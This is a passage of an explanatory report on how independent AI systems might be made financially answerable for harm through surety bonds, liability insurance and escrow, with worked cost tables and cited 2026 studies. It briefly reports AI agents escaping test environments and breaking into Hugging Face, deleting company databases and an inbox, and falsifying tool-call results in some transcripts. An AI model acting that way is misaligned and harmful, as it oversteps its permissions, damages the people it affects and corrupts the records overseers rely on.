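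A licence bond can deter harm regardless of the bonded party's present assets. According to CSLB's *Bond Basics*, a surety that has paid a claim may cancel the bond, and the state then suspends the contractor's licence unless the contractor replaces it within 30 days. An AI system under the same rule could lose its future income as well as its savings. In the earlier example, the system takes precautions only if it stands to lose more than $37,500, so a system with $20,000 in savings would take them if it also stood to lose future income worth more than $17,500. This works only if other sureties refuse to bond the system and it cares about future income.

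### Bonding an AI system that owns $20,000

Suppose a surety issues a $100,000 bond for this AI system, and the system causes $100,000 of harm. The surety pays the victim in full and recovers $20,000, so the system still owes it $80,000. The surety can collect any of that only if it can find the system and the system keeps earning.

If the chance of harm is 10% a year without precautions and 2% with them, as in the earlier example, the surety can expect to lose $8,000 a year on a careless system and $1,600 on a careful one. The smaller loss is 1.6% of the bond, well within the range that building contractors pay. The larger is 8%, more than BondExchange quotes for the worst credit scores. A system with only $20,000 at stake would skip the precautions, so the surety has to assume the larger loss unless it can make sure that the system takes them. But a surety that charges for losses it expects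 to bear is in effect an insurer.

A surety that wants to avoid losses would instead ask beforehand for $80,000 in collateral, or for a co-signer who could pay that much. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests a form of non-cash collateral called "compute bonds", under which an AI agent deposits computing time or credits and forfeits them if it breaks a contract. This might help a system with spare computing power, although a new one may have none. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), which models reputation in markets for AI agents, points out that larger stakes can also make honest work more expensive.

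Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, propose a way to set collateral for AI agents that handle other people's money. An underwriter (whoever assesses the risk and agrees to bear it) estimates the probability of failure, p, and asks the provider of the agent for collateral of

D = M / (1 + e^(−s(p − m)))

Here M is the money at risk, m is the failure probability at which the underwriter asks for half of M, and s sets how sharply the amount it asks for rises around that point. The table uses $100,000 for M, 15% for m and 20 for s. The values for m and s are among those that Hua and colleagues tested.

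| AI system | Underwriter's estimate of failure | Collateral | Can a system with $20,000 post it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, judged correctly | 2% | $6,900 | Yes |
| Careless, judged correctly | 10% | $26,900 | No |
| Careful, judged by an underwriter that mistakes one sound job in ten for a bad one | 11.8% | $34,500 | No |

A careful system with $20,000 could therefore get backing from an accurate underwriter but not from one prone to false alarms. The opposite mistake, missing bad risks, ruins the underwriter. Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with premiums set equal to the expected loss. An underwriter that judged every risk correctly finished with a deficit of 1,412, and one that missed every bad risk finished with a deficit of 67,483. They conclude that estimating risk is the main obstacle. Their simulation cannot show how many AI systems would fail to get backing, because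 they assume that providers' willingness to post collateral falls from 90% when the amount required is tiny to 10% when it equals the full sum.

A surety has little evidence for estimating the risk of a new AI system. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a reputation system fails if agents can return under a new identity. A surety may therefore suspect that a system with no record has discarded a bad one. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says that some of the most useful questions for an insurer are about the people who manage an AI agent's risks, including their powers and track record. An independent AI system may have nobody in that role.

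An AI agent seeking a bond has one advantage over a new building contractor, which is that thousands of other agents may run on the same underlying model. A surety could learn more from their failures than from a few references. That evidence becomes less useful as the agent's memory and behaviour diverge from theirs. A surety that had neither this evidence nor full security would probably refuse the bond.

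Small building firms have a milder version of this problem, and the American government has helped them since 1971. The Small Business Administration (SBA) guarantees 80% to 90% of a surety's loss on bonds for firms that cannot get them on the ordinary market. In fiscal year 2024 it guaranteed 11,092 bonds, on contracts worth $9.21 billion. A 90% guarantee would cut the surety's $80,000 loss on the AI system to $8,000, and the public fund would pay the other $72,000. The surety would then have less reason to be careful about whom it bonds, which may be why the SBA requires sureties to check each firm's credit, capacity and character and to obtain an indemnity agreement.

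The SBA's guarantee program was expensive at first. The SBA expected to guarantee about 8,000 contracts in the first three fiscal years but guaranteed 16,118. Congress gave the program's fund $130.5 million for fiscal years 1976 to 1979. It has given the fund nothing since 2010, and fees from firms and sureties now support it. A similar fund for AI systems might need public money for years before anyone knew what fees to charge.

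### Who would sign the indemnity agreement

To sign an indemnity agreement, an AI system would need the legal powers required to choose a principal, plus the power to pledge future income and to authorise the surety to act for it. It would also need a stable legal name, because American sureties protect their claim to a bonded party's assets by filing a public notice. Legislators would have to decide whether bankruptcy could discharge the system's $80,000 debt, and whether a copy of the system would owe the money too. The Idaho and Utah statutes against AI personhood would probably prevent an AI system from signing such an agreement in those states.

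A company run by an AI system, such as an A-corp or Delaware's proposed artificial intelligence company, could sign an indemnity agreement sooner than an AI system could in its own name. But a surety would probably treat it like any other company with one owner and ask the owner to sign as well. The owner would then be personally liable to the surety despite the company's limited liability.

An AI system with a co-signer could get a bond without assets of its own, but it would give up some independence. Under the usual terms, the surety can demand the whole $100,000 from the co-signer without first pursuing the AI system. The co-signer can withdraw from future bonds, typically on 30 days' notice, but remains liable on those already issued. Anyone who accepts that risk will want some control over which principals the system works for and what it does for them. The most likely co-signers are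 the developer and the current principal, which know the system best but are also the parties it may want to leave. If its co-signer withdrew and nobody else would sign, the system could not get the bond it needs to start work for a new principal, even though it would still have the right to change principals.

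## Liability insurance

An AI system that cannot find a co-signer for a surety bond might still be able to buy liability insurance. An insurer does not expect to be repaid for claims, so it is less concerned than a surety with what the system owns and more concerned with how likely the system is to cause harm.

### Proposals for insuring AI systems

The idea is decades older than any AI system that could act on it. Solum (1992), in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, imagines a program that manages trusts, which are funds that a trustee looks after for someone else. At first a human trustee signs whatever the program prepares. As the program improves, she has less to do, and eventually someone setting up a trust appoints the program instead to save her fee. One objection is that the program could not compensate the trust if it invested carelessly. Solum replies that it could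 buy insurance, perhaps for less than a human trustee would pay, and so bear the liability in practice even if it owned nothing.

This answers the objection only for careless mistakes. Solum notes that insurers may not cover a trustee's intentional wrongs, and that nobody can jail a program. He avoids the problem of theft by assuming that his trustee program cannot steal, though he concedes in a footnote that a more intelligent system might commit a crime on its own initiative. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it would be hard to assume that a capable AI system could not steal.

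Karnow's *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* (1996) describes a "Turing Registry" that would insure AI agents. A developer would submit an agent for testing, and the Registry would set a premium based on how likely the agent was to stray outside its task, what it could decide alone and how readily it obeyed remote instructions. The Registry would then insert an encrypted certificate into the agent. If airlines, hotels and other businesses let only certified agents into their computers, developers would have to pay for certificates even if no law required them.

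When a certified agent was one of the actual causes of damage, the Registry would pay regardless of who was at fault. Karnow wanted this because he thought courts would be unable to identify one legally responsible cause when many programs had caused the harm together. The same rule would help the victim of an AI system that has since changed principals, who would not have to establish whether the developer, the first principal or the system itself was to blame.

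Karnow's pricing would suit such a system less well. He treats intelligence as a measure of risk, so more capable agents pay more, as do agents that don't submit to outside control. An AI system that had left its developer would pay extra for its independence, however careful it was. He also doubts that the Registry could compensate everyone. If an agent took over a power supply and caused a brownout, the people living nearby would have no contract with the scheme, even though the case for compulsory cover is strongest for strangers like them. Because agents copy and rewrite themselves, the certificate would also somehow have to follow an agent through all its versions.

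Other writers would make cover compulsory. Levy, in *Intelligent no-fault insurance for robots*, develops a scheme of mandatory no-fault insurance for robots that injure people. The usual model is motor insurance, which most drivers must buy before they drive. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, observe that compulsory motor insurance guarantees victims a minimum amount of money and that insurers can encourage safer driving by offering discounts for it. They recommend requiring developers or deployers to buy insurance for certain uses of AI.

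Self-driving cars are changing motor insurance. Weil and colleagues note that a Waymo taxi needs no licensed and insured driver on board. They expect liability for collisions to shift from drivers to manufacturers and software companies, which are better able to absorb losses without insurance. This suggests insuring the company while a company controls the AI system. A system that has left its developer is more like an ordinary driver, who causes accidents personally and often could not pay for a serious one.

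### How the premium depends on what the insurer can check

In the invented example, precautions costing $3,000 cut the yearly chance of $100,000 of harm from 10% to 2%. Full cover costs $2,000 if the insurer can verify the precautions and $10,000 if it cannot, before the insurer's own costs and profit. Adding a 30% "loading" for those would raise the premiums to $2,600 and $13,000.

| | Insurer can verify precautions | Insurer cannot verify them |
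|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm | 2% | 10% |
| Expected loss | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Premium with 30% loading | $2,600 | $13,000 |
| Cost of precautions | $3,000 | None taken |
| System's total yearly cost | $5,600 | $13,000 |

Verification saves the system $7,400 a year, so it has a strong reason to open its records to the insurer. Verification also affects which work the system can afford to do, since a year's work worth $8,000 is profitable at the lower premium but loses money at the higher one. A system that would be careful anyway but cannot prove it pays for both the precautions and the higher premium, $16,000 in total.

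Economists call the loss of care that comes with insurance "moral hazard". The loss depends on how much the system had at stake before it was insured. A system with $100,000 of its own would take the precautions if uninsured, but would stop if it had full cover from an insurer that could not check on it, and accidents would become five times as likely. A system with $20,000 would skip the precautions with or without insurance, so cover would compensate its victims without making it less careful. Insurance therefore weakens deterrence least when an AI system is newest and poorest.

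Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists several ways insurers can get customers to take care again once they are covered. Insurers can leave part of the loss with the customer, price each customer's risk individually, monitor customers, attach conditions to cover, and refuse claims when customers have broken those conditions. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an AI insurance startup, though he says the company did not pay for the research.

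A deductible is the part of each loss that the insured must bear. In the example, if the insurer cannot check on the system, the deductible must exceed $37,500 to make precautions worthwhile to the system. Suppose it is $40,000. The insurer then covers the other $60,000, expects to pay $1,200 a year to a careful system, and charges $1,560. The system's expected yearly cost is $5,360 with precautions, including $800 for the deductible, and $5,560 without them. The system is therefore slightly better off being careful, and the insurer does not need to verify its precautions.

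The $40,000 deductible works only if the system still has that much after paying for the premium and the precautions. A system with $20,000 could pay only half the deductible, so it would skip the precautions, and a victim would be left $20,000 short. The law could require the insurer to pay the victim in full and collect the deductible from the system afterwards. The insurer would then act as a surety for the deductible and would again have to consider the system's assets.

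Under "experience rating", an insurer raises the premium after a claim. An extra $8,000 a year for five years, or $40,000 in total, would be enough to make the system careful, because precautions reduce the chance of incurring it by eight percentage points. Higher premiums could deter a system that has little saved but earns a steady income, but only if it continues to need insurance and its claims record follows it from one principal to the next.

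Claims are also a slow way to learn about a single system. An insurer might think a new system is equally likely to be careful, with about a 2% chance of a claim each year, or careless, with about a 10% chance. Five years without a claim would raise its estimate that the system is careful only from 50% to about 60%. With 1,000 copies doing similar work, the insurer could tell within a year, since careful copies would produce about 20 claims and careless ones about 100. That assumes the copies behave alike and have accidents independently, and that nobody changes the underlying model in the meantime.

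Developers change their models often. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that data on past claims will always lag behind what AI agents can do, because the length of tasks they can complete is doubling roughly every four months. It recommends that insurers base prices partly on performance tests and on "red teaming", in which testers try to make a system misbehave. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes estimating losses from records of what an agent has done, the setting it works in and what its customers stand to lose.

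Such records may not explain much. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, Li, an actuary, describes an agent that deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's AI laboratory. He reports that it was hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent had done and why. He thinks this risk is hard to price because records are thin and agents tend to behave differently when given the same task twice. An insurer facing this difficulty would charge closer to $13,000 than to $2,600.

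If an insurer refuses claims when an AI system breaks the policy's conditions, a wealthy system can become more careful, because it must then pay for the harm itself. But if the system owns little, the victim bears the loss. A law meant to protect third parties would have to make the insurer pay them anyway and seek repayment from the system later.

Researchers disagree about how much insurers reduce harm in practice. According to Trout, some point to insurers that enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, while others point to insurers that underpriced policies to win customers or encouraged policyholders to hide information that might be used against them in court. Trout concludes that insurance is most likely to reduce harm from catastrophic accidents that injure people other than a company's customers. For the AI industry, he favours a narrow requirement that a few major developers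 insure against catastrophes, ideally through one specialised insurer.

That is very different from insuring an independent AI system against a $100,000 mistake. Trout expects less benefit from insuring small risks, partly because customers already punish companies for many of them. But he also lists being judgment-proof among the problems insurance can correct, and a new AI system has that problem in an extreme form.

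### What insurers sold in late 2026

Commercial general liability insurance is the ordinary policy closest to what a bond requirement needs. American businesses buy it to cover injuries to other people, damage to their property, and claims such as defamation. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for much of the American market, issued three optional exclusions for generative AI. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* explains that the broadest, form CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. The second removes only personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to a company's products and finished work.

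By September, ISO's generative AI exclusions were on thousands of commercial general liability policies, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). Verisk, which owns ISO, is considering further exclusions for AI agents. For other kinds of business policy, the insurer WR Berkley has drafted an "absolute" exclusion that rules out any claim attributable to anyone's use of AI.

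Many older policies still cover harm from AI because they do not mention AI. Aon, an insurance broker, estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk falls under such "silent" cover, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The law firm Jones Day advised businesses in *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) that traditional policies should still cover many AI losses, but that this cover might disappear at the next renewal.

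Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has opposed the exclusions. It told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would recommend other insurers to clients who faced such exclusions. But insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it, according to Erin Kenneally, whose company plans to sell insurers evidence for pricing AI risks (quoted in Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). She says most companies have not bought a separate AI policy. In November, Lucas (2026) warned brokers in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that most of their clients had not checked whether they were still covered.

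Several insurers sell specialist cover:

- Munich Re, a large reinsurer, offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models.
- Armilla and AXA XL cover risks such as models that perform badly, produce false information or infringe intellectual property.
- AIUC and Testudo, a British AI insurer, both have links to the Lloyd's of London insurance market.
- Cowbell will sell a policy for small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents from 1 January 2027.

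Cowbell's policy comes closest to covering the harms an independent AI system might cause. According to National Law Review, the policy applies when an AI system exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval, exposes data or produces unsafe output. It can pay for the insured business's own losses and for claims by others, including for injury and property damage.

Insurers often run simulated tests of how frequently a model makes mistakes before they agree to cover it, so some of the verification in the invented example already happens for companies. But the cover available is small compared with the largest risks. Testudo's chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, told The Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by the Hindustan Times, that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but nobody sells that much.

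Cyber insurers are changing their policies too. In August, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and attacked companies, Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* reported that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their policy wording. Insurers were mostly clarifying how existing cover applies to AI, and were adding few exclusions. QBE said its cyber policies would still pay if an AI failure led to a conventional cyber incident.

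Many harms caused by AI agents do not resemble the incidents that insurance conventionally covers. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS Software deleted the company's live databases and backups in nine seconds, leaving only a three-month-old copy. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) points out that cyber policies are usually written for intruders, but this agent used a valid access token, so the loss may not have triggered such a policy. Even a policy that expressly covers AI may pay little. For example, a company with $5 million of cyber cover might have only $500,000 for an AI claim.

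### Companies are the insured

None of these products insures an AI system itself. Cowbell's customers are businesses, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists the parties that need cover as developers, companies that deploy agents, and providers of the underlying models. Li explains that AI agents are not legal persons in any jurisdiction, so they have no liability of their own for a policy to cover.

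An insurer could more easily cover a company run by an AI system, such as an A-corp, than the system itself, because the company could owe damages and sign the policy. However, a standard exclusion for generative AI, which removes only part of the cover for a shop with a chatbot, would remove nearly all of it for an AI system or a company that does everything through one.

Deliberate harm would be harder to insure as well. Karnow notes that most policies exclude the insured's willful acts, and that California law forbids insurers to cover them. Today, if an AI agent breaks into a network without its owner's knowledge, the owner can deny intending any harm and argue that the owner's insurance should pay. If the agent were the insured and a court found that it had acted willfully, the insurer could refuse to pay. Giving an AI system its own policy might therefore leave victims of deliberate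 harm with less cover than they have now. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring the insurer to pay the victim and letting the insurer recover the money from the system.

### When thousands of copies fail together

An insurer can promise to pay far more than it owns because its customers rarely all have accidents in the same year. Suppose it insures 10,000 careful AI systems like the one in the example, each with a 2% chance of causing $100,000 of harm. It collects $26 million in premiums and can expect about 200 claims, costing $20 million. If the accidents are independent, the number of claims will almost always fall between 160 and 240, and the premiums can cover 260.

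Suppose instead that all 10,000 are copies of one model, and that the 2% is the chance that a hidden fault makes every copy fail. The average yearly loss is still $20 million, but in 98 years out of 100 there are no claims, and in each of the other two there are 10,000 claims, totaling $1 billion. The insurer would need more than 38 years of premiums to cover one such year.

To be sure of paying every claim, the insurer would have to hold about $974 million on top of a year's premiums. If its investors wanted 8% a year for putting that money at risk, this would add about $7,800 per copy, raising the premium from $2,600 to $10,400, even if every copy was careful and the insurer could verify it. Making the shared fault less likely would barely reduce this extra cost, because an insurer that means to pay every claim needs nearly the same reserve for a disaster expected once in 1,000 years as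 for one expected once in 50.

Real copies would fall between these cases. They share a model but work on different tasks, with different memories and safeguards, so many of their accidents would be separate. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that three providers account for over 80% of deployments, so a defect at one of them could affect thousands of insured companies. A single AI mistake can also spread further than a person's would. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* notes that a bad chatbot answer may reach thousands of customers, while a bad email from an employee reaches one.

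Kevin Kalinich, an executive at Aon, made the same point to the Financial Times. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports his view that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the industry could not absorb 10,000 linked claims caused by one AI provider's error. Nobody knows in advance how many businesses a fault will reach or how much each will lose. Ten thousand claims of $40,000 would also total $400 million, but at $1 million each they would total $10 billion.

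*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) examines whether the failure of a widely used model meets the usual conditions for insurance. The failure is random, and insurers can partly estimate its probability from model providers' published outage reports. However, everyone using the model has a claim at the same time, and the maximum loss grows with the number of users. Customers would not pay a premium high enough to cover that loss.

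Insurers protect themselves by capping what a policy pays, which leaves victims short when claims exceed the cap. The table shows what would happen if copies of one AI system shared a single policy, each copy that failed caused $100,000 of harm, and victims divided the payout equally. The policy's limit is $50 million, the most that Munich Re offers.

| Copies that fail | Total harm | Paid to each victim | Each victim's shortfall |
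|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $50 million | $100,000 | None |
| 1,000 | $100 million | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 10,000 | $1 billion | $5,000 | $95,000 |

If the insurer instead paid claims in the order they arrived, the first 500 victims would be paid in full and the rest would get nothing. Victims who took longer to discover the harm, perhaps because the copy responsible had since changed principals, would be the most likely to go unpaid.

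Policies would also have to specify when several losses count as one. Karnow suggests that his Registry might cap payments for each agent, each site or each event. If the cap applies to each event, an insurer could argue that one fault in a shared model is one event, however many copies it affects. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that policies state in advance what connection between losses makes them count as one.

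*Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that some insurers avoid the problem by excluding large-scale outages at model providers and keeping limits in the tens of millions of dollars. It also recommends excluding losses caused by those providers' failures until insurers understand the risk better. A business that hires an AI agent can see such a failure as somebody else's, but a flaw in the provider's model is also a flaw in any AI system that runs on it. A broad version of this exclusion could therefore remove cover for many of the mistakes that the system is most likely to make.

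Spreading cover across systems built on different models would reduce the danger, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that frequent updates give hidden faults less time to build up. For catastrophes too large to insure, Weil and colleagues would expand punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss, and some writers propose that governments pay for losses above a certain level. If the law required a separate $100,000 limit for every copy, victims would not have to share a single limit. But if all 10,000 copies failed at once, the insurer would still need $1 billion immediately, and if it had priced them as independent risks, it would have collected $26 million in premiums that year.

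## Escrowed assets

An insurer promises more money than it holds, so it can be unable to pay every claim when thousands of copies of an AI system fail together. Escrow avoids this because someone deposits the money before the system starts work. But a full deposit is expensive to maintain, and whoever can collect it has a reason to allege harm that never happened.

### From deposit to payout

Leibo and colleagues suggest requiring AI agents to have registered capital or insurance to cover the damage they might do. They call this a "digital peculium" and compare it to an escrow account. In Roman law, a *peculium* was a fund that an owner granted to a slave for doing business, and it capped the owner's liability. Leibo and colleagues propose the digital version for agents with an identifiable owner. It could also back an AI system that chooses its principals, but victims could collect only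 what was in the account unless the law also let them claim against someone else.

An escrow arrangement has five steps:

1. **Deposit.** Someone gives money to a neutral holder, such as a bank or a program.
2. **Conditions.** A contract or a law specifies which events trigger a payment, how much the claimant receives and when the depositor can take back the rest.
3. **Claim.** Someone who believes that such an event has happened files a claim, and the holder stops the depositor from withdrawing the disputed sum.
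4. **Decision.** A person or a program checks the evidence against the conditions.
5. **Payment or release.** The holder pays the claimant or makes the money available to the depositor again.

Unlike a surety, the holder doesn't risk its own money, so it has no reason to ask for a co-signer or check the AI system's credit history. A deposit can also make it costly to escape a bad record. Leibo and colleagues mention tying a substantial stake to each agent's identity, so that a system that started again under a new name would need a second deposit.

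### Three designs from 2026

In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a company that provides an AI agent makes specific promises about the agent's behaviour and deposits a reserve behind each one. Despite the name, no insurer is involved. A smart contract holds the reserve and pays out under fixed rules. The contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that is very hard to alter. For example, a provider might promise that its email assistant will write only to people on a given list, set the payout at 0.1 ether (a digital currency) and deposit 1 ether, enough for ten claims.

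The provider's software records each "tool call", meaning an action such as sending an email or changing a database. After each one, it sends the user a signed code that would no longer match if anyone altered the log. A user who suspects the agent broke a promise files a claim and puts up a bond. The provider then has three days to send the log to an independent verifier, which runs a fixed test on it. If the agent broke the promise, the user gets the payout and the bond back; otherwise, the provider keeps the bond. The user also wins if the log is missing or does not match the signed codes, so a provider gains nothing by destroying the evidence.

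The payout is the same whatever the user lost. An email to the wrong person might be harmless or might ruin a business, but either way the user would receive 0.1 ether.

*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a system, Recourse, that ties the payout more closely to the loss. It covers mistakes that are at least partly reversible. The agent's operator or a surety deposits collateral. Before the agent acts, a contract fixes what the agent may touch, how to repair a mistake, what counts as evidence and how to calculate the payment.

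Suppose an agent deletes too much of a customer's database. The operator's software first restores a backup. The collateral then pays for the rows still missing and for the downtime, up to $1,000. If the company hosting the database has signed the evidence, the claim succeeds unless someone challenges it within a set period. If only the operator's software has signed it, the claim goes to outside arbitrators.

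*Quantifying Trust* describes the Agentic Risk Standard (ARS), the scheme behind the collateral formula discussed earlier. The customer puts the agent's fee in escrow, and an evaluator decides whether the agent has earned it. If the agent will also handle the customer's own money, the customer can buy cover from an underwriter, which may ask the agent's provider for collateral. In the paper's example, an agent converts $10 into Canadian dollars for a $2 fee. The underwriter charges the customer 20 cents and asks the provider for $1 in collateral. If the provider refuses, the customer can go ahead without cover.

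The table shows whose money is at risk in each design and whom it can protect.

| Design | Who deposits money | Who can claim | Who decides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable agent insurance | The agent's provider | Users registered for that session | A verifier running a fixed test | Harm that the log does not show or that takes judgement to recognise |
| Recourse | The agent's operator or a surety | The affected customer | Arbitrators, if the evidence is weak or someone objects | Leaked data, irreversible transfers, physical harm and damage to reputation |
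| ARS | The customer (fee) and the provider (collateral) | The customer | An evaluator or arbiter | Harm with no agreed money value, such as defamation or loss of privacy |

All three designs protect only an agent's customers. Hugging Face was not a customer of the OpenAI agents that broke into it, so it could not have made a claim under any of these designs. Lawmakers who wanted escrow to protect strangers would have to let strangers make claims and give them some way to obtain the agent's records.

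In each design, a company is responsible for the agent. An independent AI system would have to take that company's place, which would weaken verifiable agent insurance in particular. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues assume that the provider installs the recording software correctly and that the agent cannot tamper with it, but an AI system acting as its own provider would control the evidence against itself. They cite an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, which found agents altering the results of their tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. The principal or a neutral company would therefore need to run the recorder.

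### How well the designs recognise harm

Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues tested their system on three standard sets of tasks for AI agents. Of 709 runs in which an agent broke a rule, the system caught 451, or 64%. Many of the violations it missed depended on information that appeared only in conversation, such as whether a customer had agreed to a change. When the researchers altered the agents' software to record such permissions in a fixed format, the system caught 80%. It also reported violations in 22 of the 298 runs that had none, or 7.4%.

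Even a small rate of false alarms matters if an agent rarely breaks its promises. Suppose it breaks them on 20 of 1,000 jobs and every customer files a claim. At the test rates, the verifier would uphold about 16 of the 20 valid claims and about 73 of the 980 invalid ones, so most payouts would go to customers whose agent had kept its promises. In practice, not every customer would claim, since each would have to risk a bond, and the error rates would differ. But the example shows that a verifier needs to be right far more often than nine times in ten.

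The payment system also ran on a live blockchain, with 16 claims across 13 sessions. Recording a session cost less than one cent in fees, so cost is unlikely to be an obstacle to keeping evidence.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested Recourse mainly in a simulation with invented database failures. With only local repairs, agents caused 6,796 units of harm and the repairs undid 1,796, leaving 5,000. With Recourse, 2,470 units remained, a reduction of 2,530. Payouts account for 1,198 of that reduction. The other 1,332 came from Recourse allowing fewer risky actions, so agents caused less harm. Across ten versions of the simulation, the average reduction was about 50%.

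Ordinary escrow run by a trusted company reduced losses by the same amount as escrow on a blockchain, because it used the same payment rules. The reason to use a blockchain is therefore that the depositor and the claimant may not trust any company to hold the money. But a blockchain can be expensive to use. At one set of assumed prices, processing an undisputed Recourse claim would cost $278, more than a quarter of the $1,000 maximum payout.

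Recourse has not been used in a real dispute. On a public test network, the researchers used a stand-in for the arbitrators. They also ran 60 trials on local versions of a database, a code repository and a cloud service. In those trials, only the operator's software signed the evidence, and Recourse's rules don't allow payment on such evidence without arbitration.

ARS exists as published code, but the evidence for it comes from a simulation in which an evaluator always knows what happened. When the underwriter charged only its expected loss, customers bought cover for 45% of jobs and their losses fell by 61%. When it charged twice that, they bought cover for 13% of jobs and their losses fell by 24%. Hua and colleagues chose the numbers to test the mechanism, not describe a real market, so these results are weak evidence of how many customers would pay for cover.

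### What it costs to leave money idle

The AI system in the invented example can cause $100,000 of harm. Depositing that sum in an escrow account that pays no interest costs the system $8,000 a year if it could have earned 8% elsewhere. Insurance would cost $2,600 if the insurer could verify the system's precautions.

The full difference is larger because a depositor loses its own money when harm occurs, while an insurer bears the loss for those it insures. The table compares yearly costs, using the earlier figures for precautions, premiums and the chance of harm. Its last column combines a $40,000 deposit with insurance for the other $60,000.

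| | Insurance, precautions verified | Insurance, precautions not verified | Full escrow | $40,000 escrow plus insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precautions | $3,000 | None taken | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Premium | $2,600 | $13,000 | None | $1,560 |
| Income lost on the deposit | None | None | $8,000 | $3,200 |
| Expected forfeits | None | None | $2,000 | $800 |
| Total | $5,600 | $13,000 | $13,000 | $8,560 |

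Escrow is a poor choice for a system that can prove to an insurer that it is careful. For a system that cannot prove this, full escrow costs the same as insurance but leads to one-fifth as many accidents, provided the system cares about losing its deposit. A careful system that had to buy insurance at the price for unverified systems would pay $16,000 in total, $3,000 more than with escrow.

Combining an escrow deposit with insurance is cheaper still when the insurer cannot check how the system behaves. The $40,000 deposit guarantees that the system can pay its policy's deductible, so victims are fully covered.

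A newly independent system with $20,000 could not afford even the smaller deposit. It could borrow, but a lender would charge for the risk of losing the money as well as for its use. The charge on a $100,000 loan would be about $10,000 a year for a careful system and $18,000 for a careless one, so the lender would need to judge the system's care just as an insurer does. Developers, large principals and AI systems with several years' savings could fund a deposit more easily.

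A principal could instead build up the deposit by holding back part of the system's fees. At $10,000 a year, the deposit would take four years to reach $40,000. The system would have little to lose in the first year, when the principal knew least about it.

If the $100,000 deposit earned 4% interest, it would cost the system $4,000 a year instead of $8,000. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues also mention "restaking", which lets the same deposit back several commitments at once, but a claim on one commitment could leave the others unbacked.

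Insurance loses its cost advantage if all the copies it covers share a hidden fault. The insurer in the earlier example had to charge each of 10,000 such copies $10,400 to be sure of paying everyone. Full escrow would cost each copy $10,000, of which $8,000 is lost income and $2,000 is the expected forfeit.

The cost also depends on how long the money must stay in the account after the work ends. In verifiable agent insurance, a provider that withdraws a promise can take back its reserve after 30 days if no claims are open. The short wait keeps the cost low, but some harm takes longer to surface. If the law required deposits to remain for three years after a one-year job, a $100,000 deposit would cost $32,000 in lost income. A system that took a new job every year, with a separate deposit for each, would have $400,000 tied up by the fourth year. It could use one deposit for all four jobs,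 but then everyone harmed in those years would have to share it.

### Who gains when a deposit is forfeited

A principal that can keep an AI system's deposit by proving a breach may gain more from a false accusation than from the system's work. Labour economists know a version of this problem from the bonds that Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed in 1974, which workers would lose if their employer caught them cheating. Such bonds give workers a reason to be honest and let employers spend less on supervision.

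H. Lorne Carmichael later used the idea to criticise a popular theory of unemployment. According to that theory, firms pay more than they need to so that workers will fear losing their jobs, and the high wages leave some people without work. Carmichael objected that people who wanted those jobs could offer to pay a bond up front, which would keep them honest without firms having to pay so much. His objection raised the question of why employers so rarely ask for such bonds.

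One possible answer is that workers do not trust employers to return the money. An employer holding the bond can accuse an honest worker of cheating, dismiss them and keep the money. The need to protect its reputation discourages a firm from doing this, since nobody would post a bond with a firm known to steal them, but a firm that is about to close has little reason to protect its reputation. Arvan and Esfahani (1993), in *Why Explicit Performance Bonds Are Absent from Employment Contracts*, find a related problem. In their model, contracts with explicit bonds cannot be self-enforcing if the firm cannot credibly commit to an acceptable level of employment.

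Dickens, Katz and colleagues explain the lack of heavy penalties differently in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (1989). Firms spend a lot on monitoring workers, although simple economic theories of crime imply that they should spend very little and severely punish the few dishonest workers they catch. Dickens and colleagues think the most plausible reasons are that the law restricts penalty clauses in contracts and that harsh punishments damage morale.

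Under the legal restriction, a court might refuse to enforce a contract that made an AI system forfeit $100,000 for a mistake that cost its principal $5,000. The fixed payouts in verifiable agent insurance could be unenforceable for the same reason when they far exceed the user's loss. A statute could authorise larger forfeits, but that would make false claims more tempting. Nobody knows whether AI systems have anything like morale, though a system that could choose its principals could avoid those that demanded harsh terms.

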